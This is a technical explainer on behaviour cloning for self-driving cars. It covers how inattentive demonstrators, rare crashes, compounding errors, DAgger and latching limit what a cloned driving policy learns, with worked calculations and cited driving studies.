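Behaviour cloning typically trains a policy on the view of the road and the driver's actions, but not on where the driver was looking. The driver's attention is then a hidden variable, which influenced the actions but is missing from the data.

This matters most when a driver glances away from the road at the wrong moment. The forward camera records brake lights and a vehicle that quickly fills more of the image, while the driver, who is reading a message, keeps a steady foot on the accelerator. In the training data, this becomes an example in which the correct response to closing fast on the car ahead is to carry on. At 20 samples a second, a 1.5-second glance produces 30 such examples, and the cloning loss weights them the same as any others.

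Suppose that a set of recordings contains many examples of nearly the same view, in which the car ahead is braking hard. In 80 per cent of them the driver is attentive and brakes at 6 m/s². In the other 20 per cent the driver is looking away and doesn't brake. These numbers are invented. The policy can't tell the two groups apart, so it has to give the same output for both. If its output is a single braking value $a$, its mean squared error is:

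$$L(a) = 0.8\,(a-6)^2 + 0.2\,(a-0)^2$$

The loss is lowest at the average of the recorded actions, which is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8 m/s². The loss there is 5.76, compared with 7.2 for braking at 6 m/s², as every attentive driver did. Training therefore moves the policy away from the correct response, even with unlimited data and a perfect network.

A car travelling at 20 m/s stops in about 33 metres if it brakes at 6 m/s². At 4.8 m/s² it needs about 42 metres, and after 33 metres it is still travelling at nearly 9 m/s (20 mph). The policy brakes at 4.8 m/s² because it combines the responses of two groups of demonstrators, none of whom braked at that rate.

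The average can be worse for steering. If some drivers swerve into the next lane and others brake in a straight line, either choice may prevent a crash. A policy that averages them will steer only partway into the next lane, and the corner of the car could hit the vehicle it was meant to avoid.

Policies that output probabilities avoid this kind of blending. Trained on the same examples, such a policy would learn to give braking a probability of 80 per cent, so if it chooses actions at random according to its probabilities, it fails to brake one time in five. A policy that chooses a new action 20 times a second will soon choose to brake, and over a second its braking will average about 4.8 m/s² again. But if it chooses a plan for the next few seconds and follows it, in one emergency in five it may not brake until the plan ends.

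The example simplifies the problem by holding the view constant. As a real gap shrinks, more inattentive drivers look back at the road and brake, so the demonstrations at shorter gaps show stronger braking. A policy trained on them would also brake harder as it got closer, and would reproduce part of the drivers' delay even though it never looks away from the road.

Most inattentive driving doesn't harm the training data. If a driver glances at a phone on an empty road and holds the same speed, the recorded action is still a good example, because an attentive driver would have done the same. Judging by the earlier figures, about half of ordinary driving includes some secondary activity, but the share of misleading examples is far smaller, because an example is misleading only when inattention changed what the driver did. The invented figure of 20 per cent is probably too high for views in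 ordinary recordings where a gap is closing, because drivers seldom look away at such times.

### Can the majority correct for lapses?

The braking example also provides a good argument for behaviour cloning. A policy that outputs probabilities can always take the most probable action instead of choosing at random. In the example, that action is braking at 6 m/s², so the policy would brake every time. If lapses are spread evenly among the demonstrators, each of them fails to brake one time in five, and the policy could drive better than any of them. Training on the absolute difference between actions has the same effect here, because the loss is lowest at the median action, which is also 6 m/s².

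The argument works best if lapses are a small minority in every kind of view and there are many examples of each. Ordinary car-following meets both conditions fairly well. Drivers look ahead about 80 per cent of the time, and more reliably when a gap is closing. A large dataset also contains a huge number of moments when the car ahead slows down. Occasional lapses by demonstrators should therefore be a minor problem for routine braking.

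Recordings contain fewer examples of unusual hazards, so what most of those examples show is less dependable. Suppose again that each demonstrator has a 20 per cent chance of a lapse, independently of the others. If there is only one example of a hazard, the chance that it shows a lapse is 20 per cent. With three examples, the chance that most of them show a lapse is 10 per cent, and with eleven it is about 1 per cent. A network doesn't simply follow the majority, and it can learn from related situations, but a single bad example can matter more when the hazard resembles little else in the data.

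Many drivers may also have lapses in the same places, and more data will not help with those. On a motorway slip road, drivers look over their shoulders for a gap in the traffic, and the car in front may stop while they are looking. *Factors that Influence Drivers' Responses to Slower-Moving or Stopped Lead Vehicles* lists interchanges among the places with higher rear-end crash rates. It also reports that many drivers checked their mirrors just before it became noticeable that they were closing on the vehicle ahead, whether or not they went on to crash. If most of the drivers being imitated are looking elsewhere in a particular situation, the most common action in the data is the wrong one.

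Shared expectations cause a similar problem even when drivers are attentive. When a lead vehicle signals that it will leave the motorway, drivers reasonably expect it to clear the lane and may hold their speed. A policy trained on their driving could learn to treat a turn signal as a reason not to brake. Holding speed would be right nearly every time, but dangerous in the rare case where the vehicle stops in the lane.

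The argument is harder to defend for recordings of crashes, because selecting crashes also selects lapses. Among the 264 crashes and near-crashes in which Markkula and colleagues could time the braking, 142 drivers, or 54 per cent, were looking away when the time to collision fell to about five seconds. Of the 122 who were looking ahead, only 20 had begun emergency braking by then, so 92 per cent of all the drivers had not yet done so. A policy that learned only from these recordings and always took the most common action would not brake at that point either.

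Once a threat this urgent was in view, 241 of the 264 drivers were braking within a second. The recordings therefore contain many examples of emergency braking, but also many of drivers carrying on too long beforehand. An engineer who adds such crash recordings to a training set would have to separate the two, or the policy would learn both.

Near-crashes seem to be better teaching material than crashes because they contain fewer lapses and each one ends with a successful response. They also show hard braking, which ordinary driving almost never includes, but the braking usually starts late. The database leaves out drivers who notice the same hazard earlier and slow down gently, because they never trigger the hard-braking threshold. Markkula and colleagues acknowledge that this selection may bias their results.

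Selection probably doesn't fully explain the late braking. Markkula and colleagues used the timing pattern from their recordings to predict 73 per cent of the variation in average braking times across four driving-simulator studies. Those studies included every driver's response, so they had no such selection. This suggests that attentive people brake late when a hazard surprises them. Choosing the most common action removes the mistakes of a few inattentive drivers but not a delay that most drivers share. Recordings of ordinary driving where nothing went wrong do contain earlier responses to similar hazards.

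## How often do dangerous situations appear in ordinary driving data?

The number of crashes in a set of driving recordings depends heavily on what counts as a crash. Virginia Tech counted 82 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 milder "critical incidents" in the nearly two million miles of the 100-Car study. That is one crash every 24,000 miles, one near-crash every 2,600 and one incident every 240. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) uses a much lower rate for average US drivers, about 1.9 crashes per million miles, or one every 530,000.

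Friedrich and colleagues (2017) used a version of the SHRP 2 database with 1,465 crashes and 2,722 near-crashes in 35 million miles. Counts vary a little between analyses. The set that Dingus and colleagues (2016) used has 1,533 crashes if tyre strikes are included.

Two other sources give rates for more serious crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes benchmark crash rates for human drivers in the areas where it operates. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao et al., 2025) puts the 2023 US traffic death rate at 1.26 per 100 million miles driven.

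| What counts | Where the rate comes from | Events per million miles | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-crash | 100-Car | 380 | 2,600 |
| Near-crash | SHRP 2 | 78 | 13,000 |
| Any contact, or a tyre leaving the road | SHRP 2 | 42 | 24,000 |
| Crash or minor collision | 100-Car | 41 | 24,000 |
| The same, if the police learned of it | 100-Car | 7.5 | 130,000 |
| Crash with any reported injury | Waymo's human benchmark | 3.8 | 270,000 |
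| Reported crash | US average, from Liu and Feng | 1.9 | 530,000 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo's human benchmark | 1.6 | 620,000 |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo's human benchmark | 0.21 | 4.8 million |
| Death | US, 2023, from Li and colleagues | 0.013 | 79 million |

Injury crashes in Waymo's cities are more frequent than all reported crashes nationwide, partly because the rates are calculated differently. Waymo's benchmark covers city streets but not freeways, and it adjusts for unreported injuries. It also counts each crashed vehicle, so a two-car collision counts twice. The benchmark varies by city and is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco.

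Under-reporting explains only part of the gap between the national average and the naturalistic studies. Tesla cites a NHTSA estimate that police never hear of 60 per cent of damage-only crashes and 32 per cent of injury crashes, and notes that about 72 per cent of the crashes in NHTSA's 2023 sample of police reports involved only property damage. Correcting the national rate with these figures raises it from 1.9 to about 4.2 crashes per million miles, which is still a tenth of the SHRP 2 rate.

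Very minor events make up most of the remaining gap. In about two-thirds of the SHRP 2 crashes that Friedrich and colleagues tabulated, the car hit no other road user, animal or object, though their definition of an object leaves out kerbs and barriers. Many of these crashes were departures from the road. Only 3 per cent of near-crashes were of this kind. Near-crashes therefore provide many examples of conflicts with other road users but few of cars leaving the road.

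The 100-Car study also has a near-crash rate five times as high as SHRP 2's, even though it defines near-crashes more strictly. Much of the difference probably arises because the 100-Car study deliberately sampled risky drivers and SHRP 2's triggers missed some events. A near-crash rate seems to depend at least as much on who is driving and how analysts search for near-crashes as on how dangerous the roads are.

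### The chance of recording no crash at all

If crashes happen independently at a rate of $r$ per mile, the chance that $n$ miles of recordings contain none is:

$$P(\text{none}) = (1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn}$$

The product $rn$ is the expected number of crashes. At 1.9 crashes per million miles, the expected number in 100,000 miles of driving is 0.19, and the chance of having none is $e^{-0.19}$, about 83 per cent. At the SHRP 2 rate, the expected number over the same distance is 4.2 and the chance of having none is 1.5 per cent, but most of the crashes would be clipped kerbs and similar events.

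Public datasets are smaller than this. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares datasets, the largest of which has 1,700 hours of driving. At an assumed average of 30 mph, that is 51,000 miles. There is a 91 per cent chance that this much driving contains no reportable crash, so a policy trained on it would probably have no crashes to learn from.

Any particular type of crash is rarer still. A type that makes up 1 per cent of crashes happens 0.019 times per million miles. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one example, $rn$ has to be about 3, which takes roughly 160 million miles. One example is very little to learn from, and a 95 per cent chance of at least ten takes about 830 million miles.

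The formula assumes that every mile carries the same risk, but some drivers crash far more often than others. A small group of volunteers is therefore more likely to have no crashes than the formula predicts. Engineers who recruit careful drivers, so that the policy has good behaviour to copy, also lower the crash rate in their data.

### What "long-tail" means in a driving dataset

Driving datasets meant to capture rare situations usually contain scenes chosen for how unusual or difficult they look. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built one such dataset from logs of both manual and automated driving. Waymo sorted the logs into 11 categories, then searched them with hand-written rules and a language model that can interpret images. The rules relied on labels that software had already added, such as the positions and predicted paths of other road users.

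In a case study, the team ran this search on 6,391,012 miles of logs. The automatic filter passed 6,888 miles, or 0.1 per cent. Human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of those, which left roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03 per cent of the total.

The categories include construction zones, complex interactions at intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles cutting in, special vehicles, and objects in the road, such as animals or furniture. Two others cover manoeuvres on single-lane and multi-lane roads, one is for hand-picked scenes, and another is for anything else. None requires a crash, a near-crash or hard braking.

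At 30 mph, a 20-second clip covers a sixth of a mile, so 2,000 miles would make about 12,000 clips. By this rough conversion, a long-tail scene appears about once every 500 miles, or about a thousand times as often as a reported crash. Nearly all long-tail scenes must therefore end safely, so a policy trained on them learns mostly from demonstrators handling something unusual without an emergency.

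Many crashes also begin in ordinary scenes, such as a queue on a clear road. Waymo's categories overlap with crash data at intersections, which are one of the largest groups in its dataset and were the most common setting in NHTSA's causation survey. But the 0.03 per cent figure measures how often a scene met Waymo's criteria, so different criteria would produce a different figure.

Huang and colleagues use a narrower definition for their dataset of 20,000 clips from the automated-driving company Motional. They count an unusual object or event only if it makes the car change its behaviour, for example by braking, yielding or changing lanes. A language model scored each clip's difficulty from 1 to 10, and human experts confirmed 82 per cent of those scoring 5 or more. This rule selects scenes in which the recorded action differs from routine driving, which is useful for cloning, but it includes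 some that aren't dangerous, such as a calm lane change around roadworks.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng argue that rare events are hard to learn from even when a dataset contains some. They call this the "curse of rarity", and Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, set out the mathematics. Training repeatedly estimates which small change to a network's parameters would most improve its score. This direction is the gradient, and the software estimates it from a batch of $n$ examples:

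$$\tilde{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i$$

Here $Y_i$ is the gradient from example $i$. Suppose that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average, so that all the useful information comes from safety-critical ones. A second estimate, $\hat{\mu}$, sets the contribution of every ordinary example to zero. It has the same expected value as the first but less noise. If the size of an example's gradient also doesn't depend on whether the example is critical, then for each parameter:

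$$\operatorname{Var}(\tilde{\mu}) \ge \frac{1}{p}\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\mu})$$

If the share of safety-critical examples, $p$, is one in a million, the usual estimate has at least a million times the variance, because the few useful examples are mixed with a huge number that add only noise.

In behaviour cloning, the first condition tends to hold late in training and the second early. Early on, the network learns from ordinary examples to stay in its lane and follow the car ahead, so their average contribution is far from zero. Once the network copies ordinary driving accurately, the average is close to zero, but so is each individual contribution, while an unfamiliar emergency can still produce a large gradient. The million-fold factor is therefore probably much too pessimistic for cloning.

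Liu and Feng say that the conditions simplify the theory and need not hold strictly. Their main example is a different task, in which a network learns to control surrounding traffic to challenge an automated car. The theorem fits that case better because such a network learns almost nothing from ordinary driving.

A simpler version of the argument does apply to cloning, because critical moments make up a very small share of the data. At 30 mph and 20 samples a second, a million miles of driving produces 2.4 billion samples. If the last five seconds before each reported crash count as critical, about 190 of those samples are critical, or one in 13 million. With SHRP 2's broader definition of a crash, the share is about one in 570,000. Liu and Feng report that standard remedies for unbalanced data, such as giving rare classes more weight, usually work for ratios below 1,000 to one.

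#### Why many variables make it worse

A driving scene varies in its weather, light, road layout, surface, speeds and the behaviour of everyone nearby. Ten such factors with three settings each give 59,049 combinations. The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the term "curse of dimensionality" for the way combinations multiply as a problem gains variables. Rare events are scattered across these combinations, so even a dataset with several hundred crashes may contain very few that closely resemble each other.

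Li and colleagues point out that several minor problems can be dangerous in combination. For example, a slightly slippery road, slightly late braking and fairly poor visibility might each be unremarkable but cause a crash together. They raise this as a problem for simulators that vary each factor independently. It should also affect searches of real recordings, since a filter that checks for one extreme value at a time would miss such combinations.

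Counting combinations overstates the problem, because a network doesn't need an example of each one. If it has learned to brake for a stopped van in daylight, it may well brake for a stopped lorry at dusk. Liu and Feng accept that deep learning has handled enormous numbers of possibilities in image recognition and the board game Go, where useful examples are plentiful. They also note that people typically learn to drive with less than 100 hours of training, and suggest that systems with better reasoning could learn from similarly little.

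The comparison with people is limited because new drivers already have years of experience of the physical world. Even so, they crash more than other drivers. In the SHRP 2 data that Friedrich and colleagues used, drivers aged 16 to 19 were 15 per cent of the volunteers but had 24 per cent of the crashes. The figures aren't adjusted for mileage, and teenagers may also take more risks. But the figures are consistent with the idea that a learner can pick up ordinary driving quickly and take much longer to handle rare dangerous situations well.

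### Can large fleets supply the missing examples?

Companies can collect far more data than researchers can, which is the best reply to the curse of rarity. Tesla reports that its manually driven US fleet has more than three million cars and covers over 30 billion miles a year. At the average US crash rate, those cars would be in about 57,000 reportable crashes annually, including 570 of a type that makes up 1 per cent of crashes. The fleet takes about two days to cover 160 million miles, the distance needed to make at least one crash of that type likely.

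A company doesn't have to store video of every mile driven. Liu and Feng describe a Tesla patent application for software that runs in the cars and picks out useful moments. In "shadow mode", the driving system runs in the background while a person drives, and the software flags moments when the system's decisions differ from the driver's. Liu and Feng add that the literature gives no details of how well this works. The software would probably miss situations where the driver makes a mistake and the system would have made the same one, because there is no difference to flag.

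Tesla's *Article 39*, a document supporting its application for European approval, describes a network that learns to imitate good human driving. The company trains it on selected clips, including critical situations that most drivers may never encounter. Selecting clips directly addresses the calculation that dangerous events will be missing from the training data, because that calculation assumes engineers train on whatever a small group of drivers happened to record.

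Totals for assisted and driverless miles are also large, but the actions recorded in those miles come mostly from the driving system, except when a person takes over. Copying the system's actions would teach a policy to drive as an existing one already does. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists 1.48 million active subscriptions to its supervised driving system. A November 2026 post on Sina Auto puts the distance driven with Tesla's driver assistance at 27.5 billion kilometres, or about 17 billion miles. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

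In 2022, Liu and Feng described a "dilemma zone" in which automated cars were not safe enough to deploy widely but could not become safer without the data from wide deployment. That part of their argument is now out of date, because Waymo has since deployed at scale. But its total of 271 million miles is still a short distance for the rarest events. At the 2023 US death rate, human drivers would have had about three or four deaths over that distance.

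#### Variety within a type

A company that collects driving data on a large scale has probably seen an example of nearly every common type of crash, but it may not have enough variety within each type. Suppose engineers sort the 570 yearly examples of one type by three kinds of weather, day or night, four kinds of road, five ranges of speed and five kinds of other road user. That makes 600 combinations, or about one example each. The real examples would cluster in common conditions, leaving many combinations empty. More years of driving would fill some of the gaps, and the driving system would have to generalise to the rest.

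Near-misses can add variety to training data because they are more common than crashes. Li and colleagues argue that learning from crashes alone is statistically inefficient, and they propose adding near-misses to which a model assigns a high crash probability. Deciding which events qualify is difficult. They acknowledge that many events with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and that researchers don't agree on a threshold for danger. A loose threshold would fill the training set with routine close driving, while a strict one would leave few examples. Liu and Feng also want near-misses included, so that training reflects successful avoidance as well as failure. Crash and near-miss recordings both still need to be checked for drivers who reacted late.

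#### The weight of rare examples

Collecting more miles doesn't by itself change the share of dangerous moments in the data. A fleet that drives a thousand times as many miles records about a thousand times as many crashes, but also about a thousand times as much ordinary driving. If engineers trained on all of it, emergencies would have the same tiny total weight in the cloning loss as before.

Engineers can raise the share of dangerous situations in a training set by choosing which clips to include. Five seconds from each of 57,000 crashes comes to about 79 hours, which would be 1 per cent of a training set that also included 7,800 hours of ordinary driving. A small dataset could reach the same share only by repeating its few emergencies thousands of times, and the network might then memorise their details. A large fleet can provide distinct examples, which is probably its most useful contribution.

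Extra weight can also distort what the policy learns. Suppose drivers brake hard for one in 10,000 pedestrians standing at the kerb, and the camera images don't show what made that case different. If engineers give the braking examples 1,000 times their normal weight, they make up about 9 per cent of the total weight for such scenes. A policy that outputs the average action would then brake at roughly 9 per cent of emergency force for almost every pedestrian at a kerb.

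The distortion is smaller if engineers select clips by what is in the scene rather than by what the driver did. If they give more weight to every clip of a pedestrian at the kerb, braking stays as rare among those clips as before. Waymo's categories mostly work this way. Huang and colleagues select only clips in which the car changed its behaviour. This yields more examples of useful reactions, but engineers would need to add similar scenes in which the right response was to carry on.

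## Why can a cloned driver's small errors grow?

A larger set of recordings will contain more hazards, but it may still show very few cars badly placed in their lane, because competent drivers seldom let that happen. Pomerleau, who designed one of the first neural networks to steer a real vehicle, worried about this gap. *ALVINN* (1989) described his small network, which used a coarse camera image and laser range readings to choose among 45 steering directions. It drove a converted Chevrolet van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through woods on the Carnegie Mellon campus.

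That version learned from 1,200 computer-generated images, which showed the road from many positions. Pomerleau hoped to train the next version on a person's driving, but warned that the network would need examples of getting back to the centre of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving.

Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, solved the problem by generating the missing views from real ones. While a person drove down the middle of the road, software shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, so that the van appeared up to 1.75 metres out of place. The software also adjusted the steering paired with each shifted image to correct for the displacement. After about five minutes of training at 4 mph, the network could drive at 20 mph, the van's top speed.

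The software held 200 examples. Whenever 15 new ones arrived, it discarded the 10 that the network handled best, so that examples from long straights did not displace those from bends. It also discarded five at random, which gradually removed examples of the driver briefly steering the wrong way.

Shifting an image works because a programmer can calculate how an empty road looks from half a metre to the left, and which way to steer from there. It would be much harder to calculate how the driver of an oncoming lorry would react to a van half a metre out of place.

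### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves a limit on how much damage this gap in the recordings can do, and the limit grows with the square of the horizon. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the theorem, and Sokolov's lecture *Behavioral Cloning* (2018) goes through a proof.

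Each step of a drive has a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 is as bad as possible. $J(\pi)$ is the total cost that a policy $\pi$ can expect over $T$ steps, and $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the cloned policy $\hat{\pi}$ picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations that arise when the demonstrator drives. An open-loop test on held-out recordings estimates this number. A simplified version of the proof assumes that $\varepsilon$ is the same at every step:

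1. Until the policy first departs from what the demonstrator would do, the car is in situations that the demonstrator would also have reached. The chance of a first error at any given step is therefore at most $\varepsilon$.
2. The chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. The chance of an error by step $t$ is therefore at most $t\varepsilon$.
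3. After an error, the car may be somewhere the recordings never went. Low error on the recordings guarantees nothing there, so the proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at every step from then on.
4. The extra cost at step $t$ is therefore at most $t\varepsilon$, and adding up all the steps gives the bound:

$$J(\hat{\pi}) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} t\varepsilon \;=\; \frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,\varepsilon \;\le\; T^2\varepsilon$$

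Take an error rate of 0.001 and a horizon of 100 steps, which is five seconds of driving at 20 decisions a second. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the policy would make 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 of them per run, or one in every ten runs. The quadratic bound allows a cost of 100² × 0.001 = 10, a hundred times as much. (The sum in the middle of the formula is tighter, at 5.05, but it relies on the error rate being the same at every step.)

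The bound depends on measuring $\varepsilon$ in the demonstrator's situations. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) restates the theorem with the error measured in the situations the policy gets into. The inequality still holds, but it no longer captures covariate shift. A policy that disagrees with the demonstrator in 0.1 per cent of the situations it meets will make an average of 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps, regardless of how it reached those situations.

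#### A case that reaches the bound

A cloned policy can do as badly as the upper bound allows, even though an upper bound can be far above what happens in practice. Sokolov and Janson (2024) give a three-state example in *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*. In a driving version, a car starts at the end of a slip road and can move into the lane or onto the hard shoulder. The demonstrator always takes the lane and stays there. The cloned policy chooses the shoulder one time in ten, and once in the lane it drives perfectly.

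On recordings of 100 steps, the policy has a 10 per cent chance of error at the first step and no chance of error afterwards, so its average error is 0.001. On the road, that first error puts the car on the shoulder in one run out of ten. The demonstrator would steer back immediately, but no recording shows a car on the shoulder, so in the worst case the car stays there for the rest of the run. If each step there counts as one error, the expected number of errors per run is 0.1 × 100 = 10, as the bound allows.

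At this error rate, the bound is uninformative for drives longer than 50 seconds. A one-minute drive takes 1,200 steps, so $T^2\varepsilon$ is 1,440, but the total cost cannot exceed 1,200. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, suggests reading $T$ as how long one mistake can keep having effects. If a car always gets back to normal within five seconds, its effective horizon is about 100 steps, even on a drive of several hours. Later results show that errors can grow more slowly or more quickly than quadratically, depending on the policy and on how the vehicle responds to errors.

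### DAgger

Ross and colleagues showed the problem in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A person steered the kart, and the researchers trained a simple policy to imitate that steering from a shrunken screen image. Bagnell reports that when the policy steered, the kart fell off the track three or four times a lap.

Bagnell also rules out the usual explanations. The policy was not too simple, because the same kind of policy later drove well. It had not merely memorised the recordings, because its error on held-out data was close to its training error. More laps from the human driver did not help, because they nearly all looked alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake.

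Ross and Bagnell's earlier proposals included training a separate policy for each time step, in order, with each one learning from the situations that the previous ones had led to. This is impractical for a drive of thousands of steps. Ross and colleagues therefore developed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which trains a single policy in rounds:

1. The demonstrator drives, and engineers train a first policy by ordinary cloning.
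2. That policy drives, and the software records the situations it gets into.
3. For each of those situations, the demonstrator provides the action they would have taken. The software records the answer, but the car doesn't act on it.
4. Engineers add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep whichever policy does best in validation.

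If the policy steers too close to the edge, the next round of training includes the demonstrator's correction from that position. With one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

Ross and colleagues found a similar pattern in Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a planning program that could see the game's internal state. The program always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so it was never pressed against one. The cloned Mario sometimes was, and it stayed stuck there. Under DAgger, Mario also got stuck in the early rounds, but the program then provided the right action for that position.

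The gain was much smaller in a third test, which involved reading handwritten words one letter at a time. Cloning got 83.6 per cent of letters right and DAgger got 85.5 per cent. Each guess changed only a small part of the next input, the identity of the previous letter, and didn't affect the image of the next letter. A long sequence of decisions therefore makes errors grow quickly only if the decisions change much of the policy's next input, as steering does.

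### Recoverability

Ross and colleagues prove a different bound for a policy whose error rate $\varepsilon$ is measured in its own situations:

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the largest total cost that one wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. A small $u$ means high recoverability. In the proof, the policy drives for some number of steps and then hands over to the demonstrator. Delaying the handover by one step adds at most $u$ times the chance of a wrong action on that step. Delaying it from the start of the run to the end, over all $T$ steps, therefore adds at most $uT\varepsilon$.

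With the same error rate and horizon as before, the bound is 0.1 if $u$ is 1 and 0.5 if $u$ is 5. If one wrong action can ruin the whole run, $u$ is 100 and the bound is 10, the same as for cloning. Ross and colleagues point out that $u$ stays small when the demonstrator can recover within a few steps.

Errors quickly become harder to recover from in the seconds before a crash. In the earlier example of two cars travelling 1.2 seconds apart, the second driver can avoid a collision by braking within 1.2 seconds of the first. Early in that interval, one more step without braking makes almost no difference, because a demonstrator who took over would still stop in time. By the end of the interval, one more step makes the collision unavoidable. If a crash adds a penalty of 1 for every remaining step, $u$ rises from nearly zero to nearly the number of steps left.

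Since $u$ is the worst value over all situations the policy can reach, a single such moment is enough to make the bound large. The bound is therefore pessimistic for driving in general, where most mistakes are harmless, but realistic for the situations in crash files. Training a policy on its own mistakes can keep the car out of those situations, but it can't make a late response work once the car is in one.

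DAgger's guarantee has other conditions. Its $\varepsilon$ is the lowest error that any single policy of the chosen kind can achieve on all the situations collected, which may be higher than the error on tidy recordings. The proof also requires a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which deep networks generally lack, though Bagnell reports that the method often works well without it.

People are also awkward demonstrators for this purpose because they have to give rapid steering corrections without the car responding, as Spencer and colleagues note. On a public road, step 2 would mean letting a half-trained policy get into trouble to record the situations that result. Both difficulties are smaller in a simulator with a program as the demonstrator.

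### Latching

Errors can grow more directly when a policy receives its own recent actions as an input or can infer them from the car's speed. Spencer and colleagues use the example of a car approaching a yellow light. In recordings, a driver who was braking a moment ago is nearly always still braking, so a policy can learn to predict the next action from the previous one instead of from the light. If the policy then brakes by mistake, that braking leads it to keep braking. Spencer and colleagues call this latching, and it has occurred repeatedly in driving experiments.

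A rough calculation shows that a policy that only repeats the demonstrator's last action can score well. Kieto's simulated car was braking in 2 per cent of samples. If each period of braking lasted two seconds, or 40 samples, there would be one such period in every 2,000 samples. The policy would be wrong twice in that time, once when the braking started and once when it stopped, so its error rate would be 0.001, the same as in the earlier examples. In closed loop it would have only its own last action to copy, so it would never start braking, and if something else applied the brakes it would never release them.

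In a less extreme case from Sokolov's lecture, the right answer is the same at every step, and the policy repeats its own previous answer except for a 0.001 chance of switching. Over 100 steps, the formula gives an average of 4.7 wrong answers per run. In a test that supplied the correct previous answer each time, the average would be only 0.1. Most runs contain no errors, but in the few that go wrong, the policy usually stays wrong for a long time.

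Engineers can't simply remove the past from the input. Bagnell describes a small drone that learned from a human pilot to fly between trees. It would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding another. Bagnell concludes that such a policy needs memory. Spencer and colleagues add that policies often need their past actions as input to act smoothly.

Pomerleau had already dealt with a version of this problem in 1989. One of ALVINN's inputs indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and the network had to output that comparison for the current image. Because the answer rarely changes between images, the network could have copied the input to its output. Pomerleau gave that input random values early in training, so the network first learned to judge from the camera image.

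### Causal confusion or covariate shift?

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), explain latching as a mistake about causes. In their account, which Spencer and colleagues quote and dispute, the policy treats the demonstrator's earlier braking as the cause of the later braking, when the light caused both. De Haan and colleagues consider worse driving by a policy with more information, such as a history of past inputs, a telltale symptom of this mistake once the situations change.

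Spencer and colleagues reply that the problem is covariate shift, made worse because the policy's actions affect its later inputs. Two variables are confounded if their association in the recordings differs from what an experiment would find. Spencer and colleagues found no such confounding in the test set-ups that de Haan and colleagues used, because the data contained every relevant variable. Cloning would learn the right rule if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a policy flexible enough to match the demonstrator.

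On this view, latching comes from limited data or a limited policy. The policy makes few errors, but they cluster at the moments when the action should change, and feedback then multiplies them. Spencer and colleagues also repeated experiments from earlier papers, including one by de Haan and colleagues, that had reported weak results for cloning. Cloning did reasonably well when they used stronger optimisation and different kinds of policy. This is good evidence that those particular failures did not come from a deep confusion about causes.

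The two accounts differ in substance when the data leave out a cause of the demonstrator's action. Suppose a driver brakes on hearing a siren, and the car records video but no sound. The recordings show no reason for the braking, so the best clue that the driver will brake is that the driver is already braking. More recordings only confirm this pattern. But when the policy drives, its own earlier braking is not evidence of a siren. Spencer and colleagues concede that de Haan and colleagues are right about such cases, in which performance stays poor even with infinite data.

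More varied recordings or a more flexible network can solve the problem if the data contain all the causes of the demonstrator's actions. Otherwise, engineers need another sensor or some way for the demonstrator to intervene. DAgger would only partly help with the siren. The demonstrator's corrections would teach the policy not to treat its own braking as a reason to brake, but the policy still couldn't detect the siren.

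Hidden causes are probably much more common on real roads than in the benchmarks Spencer and colleagues examined. Besides the driver's own glances, the data may leave out sounds, a wave from another driver, and things outside the cameras' view. The paper's brief concession about hidden causes therefore matters more for driving than its length suggests.

### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes, which they call easy, Goldilocks and hard. The division depends on whether the policy can match the demonstrator exactly and, if it can't, on how the situations it reaches compare with the demonstrator's. They measure the second condition with a density ratio:

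$$\frac{\rho_{\hat{\pi}}(s)}{\rho_{\pi^*}(s)} \le C \quad \text{for every situation } s$$

The top of the fraction is how often situation $s$ comes up when the policy drives, and the bottom is how often it comes up when the demonstrator drives. If the human demonstrator has a wheel on the lane line for one second in 10,000 and the policy for one second in 1,000, the ratio is 10. If the policy reaches a situation that the demonstrator never does, the ratio is infinite.

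| Regime | Condition | Limit on cloning's extra cost | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The policy can match the demonstrator exactly | Zero, with enough data | More data and a flexible enough policy |
| Goldilocks | It cannot, but the density ratio never exceeds $C$ | The smaller of $TCu\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$ | Reweighting the recordings with the help of a simulator |
| Hard | It cannot, and the density ratio is infinite | $T^2\varepsilon$ | Asking the demonstrator again, as in DAgger |

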